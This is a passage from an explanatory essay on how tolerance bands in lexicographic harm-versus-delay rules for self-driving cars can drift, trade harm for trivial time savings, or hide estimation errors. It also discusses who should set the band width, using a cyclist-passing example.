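For a vehicle, the preference cycle is the worst of these defects because it removes the limit on harm. A band measured from the safest option keeps the choice within δ of the lowest available harm. Intervals keep it within one interval width, as long as the interval has an upper limit. Menu dependence and cliffs can waste time and make the car hard to predict, but neither lets small increases in harm add up to a close pass. The planner can easily avoid chains of pairwise comparisons within a single round of replanning, but this is harder over many rounds.

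### Drift from one replanning cycle to the next

A designer might measure the band from the current plan to keep the car from switching back and forth ten times a second. In each cycle, the planner could then accept up to 0.05 more harm than in the cycle before. After ten cycles, or one second, the plan could carry 0.50 more harm than the original, and after forty cycles it could be the close pass. This can happen if the planner can reduce the clearance by a few centimetres at a time. The four trajectories in the table are too far apart for it, since going from B to C adds 0.58.

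Tversky describes a car buyer who makes the same mistake. The basic model costs $2,089. The buyer adds power steering for $78, a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64, because each extra seems negligible beside the price of the car. After more such extras, the car costs $2,593. The buyer may then prefer the basic model, because the extras together are not worth $504.

Measuring from the safest trajectory now available breaks this chain, because the current plan no longer sets the limit. Harm can still drift upward, though more slowly, because the car's own movement changes which trajectories are available. Suppose the lowest harm is 1.00 and the planner picks a plan with a harm of 1.05 that starts by moving out. A moment later, dropping back behind the cyclist has become risky, and the safest plan left has a harm of 1.05, so the new limit is 1.10. Every choice stays within the band while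 the total rises. This is how the small losses in the bound by Wray and colleagues accumulate.

A budget stops both kinds of drift. At the start of the encounter, the planner records the lowest harm, 1.00. From then on, the harm already risked plus the harm still expected must stay within 1.05. The harm already risked has to count even if nothing happened, because over many encounters some of these risks will cause harm. If another driver's mistake pushes every plan above the limit, the planner needs a fallback, such as the safest remaining plan.

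A budget for the whole trip would have the same flaw as a shared risk threshold, because passing one cyclist could use it all up. A separate budget for each encounter better fits the idea that every cyclist is owed protection.

### Allowances for a whole plan

Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein worked on this kind of total allowance in 2015. *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) describes the method, which is sequential solving with slack applied to the expected total from the starting state. Each stage is a constrained decision process, as in capping average harm, except that the method calculates the cap and the designer doesn't set it directly.

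The alternative is to give each action its own small slack. Pineda and colleagues showed that this can lead to plans arbitrarily worse than the best plan within the total allowance. In the cyclist example, for instance, a planner that spreads an allowance of 0.05 evenly over the 80 cycles of a pass gives each cycle 0.000625. Moving out to pass wide adds 0.02 in a single decision, 32 times that share, so the car stays behind the cyclist even though the total allowance would cover the pass.

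Miura and colleagues show that a total allowance, like a cap on average harm, has the drawback that the best plan may involve random choices. In the cyclist example, B uses only 0.02 of a 0.05 allowance. If the allowance applies to the average, the car can use the other 0.03 by choosing D in about one encounter in 66. This saves an average of 0.15 seconds per encounter and gives one cyclist in 66 a close pass. A designer can forbid random choices, but Pineda and colleagues showed that finding the best plan is then NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Miura and colleagues note that plans without randomness can still be worth computing when people need to be able to interpret them.

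Miura and colleagues also prove that at least one best plan is certain to reach the goal, which a constrained process with too tight a cap can't guarantee. The proof assumes that any plan that might never arrive has an infinite cost on the first objective. This is reasonable when the first objective is travel time, but it fails when the first objective is harm, because in the model a car parked at the kerb can wait forever without adding any harm. The freezing robot problem therefore returns unless the designer sets a deadline or restricts the choice to plans that reach the goal.

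Agents that learn by trial and error face the same accounting problem. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, studied thresholded Q-learning, the method that Li and Czarnecki adapted for city driving. Vamplew and colleagues had already found that it fails when the most important objective builds up along the way, as expected harm does, because it ignores the reward already received.

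Tercan and Prabhu found another failure in a maze where the agent's first objective is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid penalty tiles. The only reward for the first objective comes at the goal. With a fixed threshold and discounting, only the last move meets the threshold, so the agent ignores the tiles everywhere else. Without discounting, every move meets the threshold, so the agent need not reach the goal.

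Measuring a slack from the best action doesn't solve this. If the discount is 1% per step, a step away from the goal loses about 2% of the current value, counting the step back. A slack that allows one such step also allows the next, so the agent can wander indefinitely.

Tercan and Prabhu's own algorithm adjusts the whole policy instead. It improves the first objective until that objective reaches its threshold, then improves the second only in directions that also improve the first by a margin. It needs the margin because a direction that leaves the first objective unchanged over a tiny step can worsen that objective over a step of realistic size.

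In the maze test closest to driving, the agent's first priority was to avoid penalty tiles and its second was to save time. Seven of ten training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of 100 episodes. When reaching the goal was the first priority and avoiding the tiles the second, only four runs did. The algorithm solves problems on which the older method fails, but not reliably, even in a small maze.

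### Harm spent on trivial gains

A plain band will use up the whole harm allowance for any saving of time, however small, though people may think of its width as a maximum that the car rarely reaches. If the planner found a variant of B with a harm of 1.049 and a delay of 11.9 seconds, it would switch to it, even though this would save only about 40 days of delay for each additional serious injury, compared with 44 years for going from A to B.

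When trajectories vary continuously, the car usually ends up at the edge of the band, so the width is closer to the typical extra harm than to a rare maximum. Over 100 million encounters, a width of 0.05 can mean five additional serious injuries. A weighted sum inside the band keeps the car from adding a lot of danger for a small saving, but the width still determines how much danger it may add when the saving is large.

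### What the width could be based on

One way to set the width of a band is by the error in the harm estimates. Tversky gives the example of an employer who values intelligence above experience but knows that test scores are unreliable, and so treats scores within three points of each other as equal. In driving, the band should be wide enough to cover differences that the planner can't reliably detect. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The planner would then need a measured difference of about 0.23 to be 95% confident that the trajectory with the lower estimate is safer.

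Basing the band's width on measurement error gives a car with less accurate estimates more freedom. If the standard deviation rises to 0.26, the width rises to 0.60 and the band includes C, so the car leaves less room when it passes.

Failing to show that one trajectory is safer doesn't show that the two are equally safe. If the harm estimates are 1.00 and 1.20 and the errors are as likely to go one way as the other, the best guess is still that the second trajectory adds 0.20 units of harm. A planner that always ignores such differences will add that harm on average. Measurement error is a good reason not to treat 1.00 and 1.02 as clearly different, but deciding whether the time saved is worth a probable 0.20 units of harm requires a value judgment.

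The width of a band could also be based on the smallest difference in harm that people can notice. Luce's theory is built on such differences, and *Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) uses them to compare gains and losses between people, an idea it traces to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881. A designer could similarly compare the smallest change in passing distance that a cyclist notices with the smallest change in delay that a passenger notices.

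*Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* cites Weber's law, according to which the smallest noticeable change is proportional to the starting level. A change that a cyclist would notice on a quiet lane might go unnoticed beside heavy traffic. This would support setting the band's width as a percentage of the lowest harm.

Noticeable differences are a sensible measure of comfort but a poor measure of danger. Nobody can feel the difference between a one-in-a-million and a two-in-a-million risk of serious injury, but over 100 million encounters it amounts to 100 more serious injuries. Cyclists notice how close a passing car comes, but a harmless pass may frighten them, and they may be unaware of a car that nearly hit them from behind.

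The remaining basis for setting the width is the level of extra risk that the public accepts. The width is then a moral judgement about how much danger a car may add for someone else, here the cyclist, to save its passenger time, although it sets no fixed rate of risk per second saved. If a legislature expected two billion automated passes a year and accepted at most 20 additional serious injuries in total from them, the width would be 0.01. That is too narrow to allow B, so the car would stay behind the cyclist. A limit of 40 would allow B. People who considered only the totals might choose 20 without realising that it would keep cars behind cyclists for an extra 28 seconds, so they would also need to see the effect on the manoeuvre.

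Who should set the width of a tolerance band depends on what the band is meant to allow for. Engineers can measure estimation error, though someone independent should check the result, because a manufacturer that reports larger errors gets a wider band. Psychologists can measure what people notice. Neither group has special authority to decide how much danger a cyclist should bear for a passenger's convenience, and a manufacturer has even less, since it sells cars to the people who save the time. That decision belongs with a public body in which cyclists have a say, and a company that sets a wide band and calls it a sensor tolerance takes the decision away from them.

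### Errors larger than the band

The two main reasons for using a tolerance band require opposite changes to its width when the planner's estimates get worse. A band meant to absorb measurement error should be wider, but one meant to limit the danger to the cyclist should be narrower, because the planner can apply the limit only to its estimates, and the actual danger may be higher.

Suppose every estimate is within ε of the true harm. Let s be the trajectory that is really the safest, x the one the planner chooses, and ĥ an estimated harm. Then

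h(x) ≤ ĥ(x) + ε ≤ ĥ(s) + δ + ε ≤ h(s) + δ + 2ε

The true harm can therefore exceed the minimum by as much as δ + 2ε. With a width of 0.05 and errors of up to 0.1, the excess can reach 0.25, five times the width of the band. To guarantee a true limit of 0.05, the designer has to set the width to 0.05 − 2ε, which is possible only if no error exceeds 0.025. If errors can reach 0.1, no width can guarantee that limit.

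This is the worst case, and errors that affect all trajectories alike cancel out. But a planner choosing among many candidates is more likely to accept one whose harm it has underestimated, because the underestimate makes that trajectory look safe enough. Suppose 1,000 trajectories all have a true harm of 1.00 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest estimate will be around 0.68, so a band of 0.05 measured from it will contain only a handful of the 1,000. Delay then has little influence, even though all the trajectories are equally safe. Real errors are less independent, since neighbouring trajectories share most of them.

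A consistent mistake about one kind of manoeuvre is more dangerous. If the planner assumes that cyclists nearly always ride straight, it might estimate D's harm at 1.04 instead of 3.00. D then falls inside a band of 0.05, and the car chooses it because it is the quickest. The cyclist bears 2.00 units of extra harm, forty times the width of the band, but the log records no breach of the limit. An auditor would find the mistake only by comparing the estimates with how often cyclists actually swerve.
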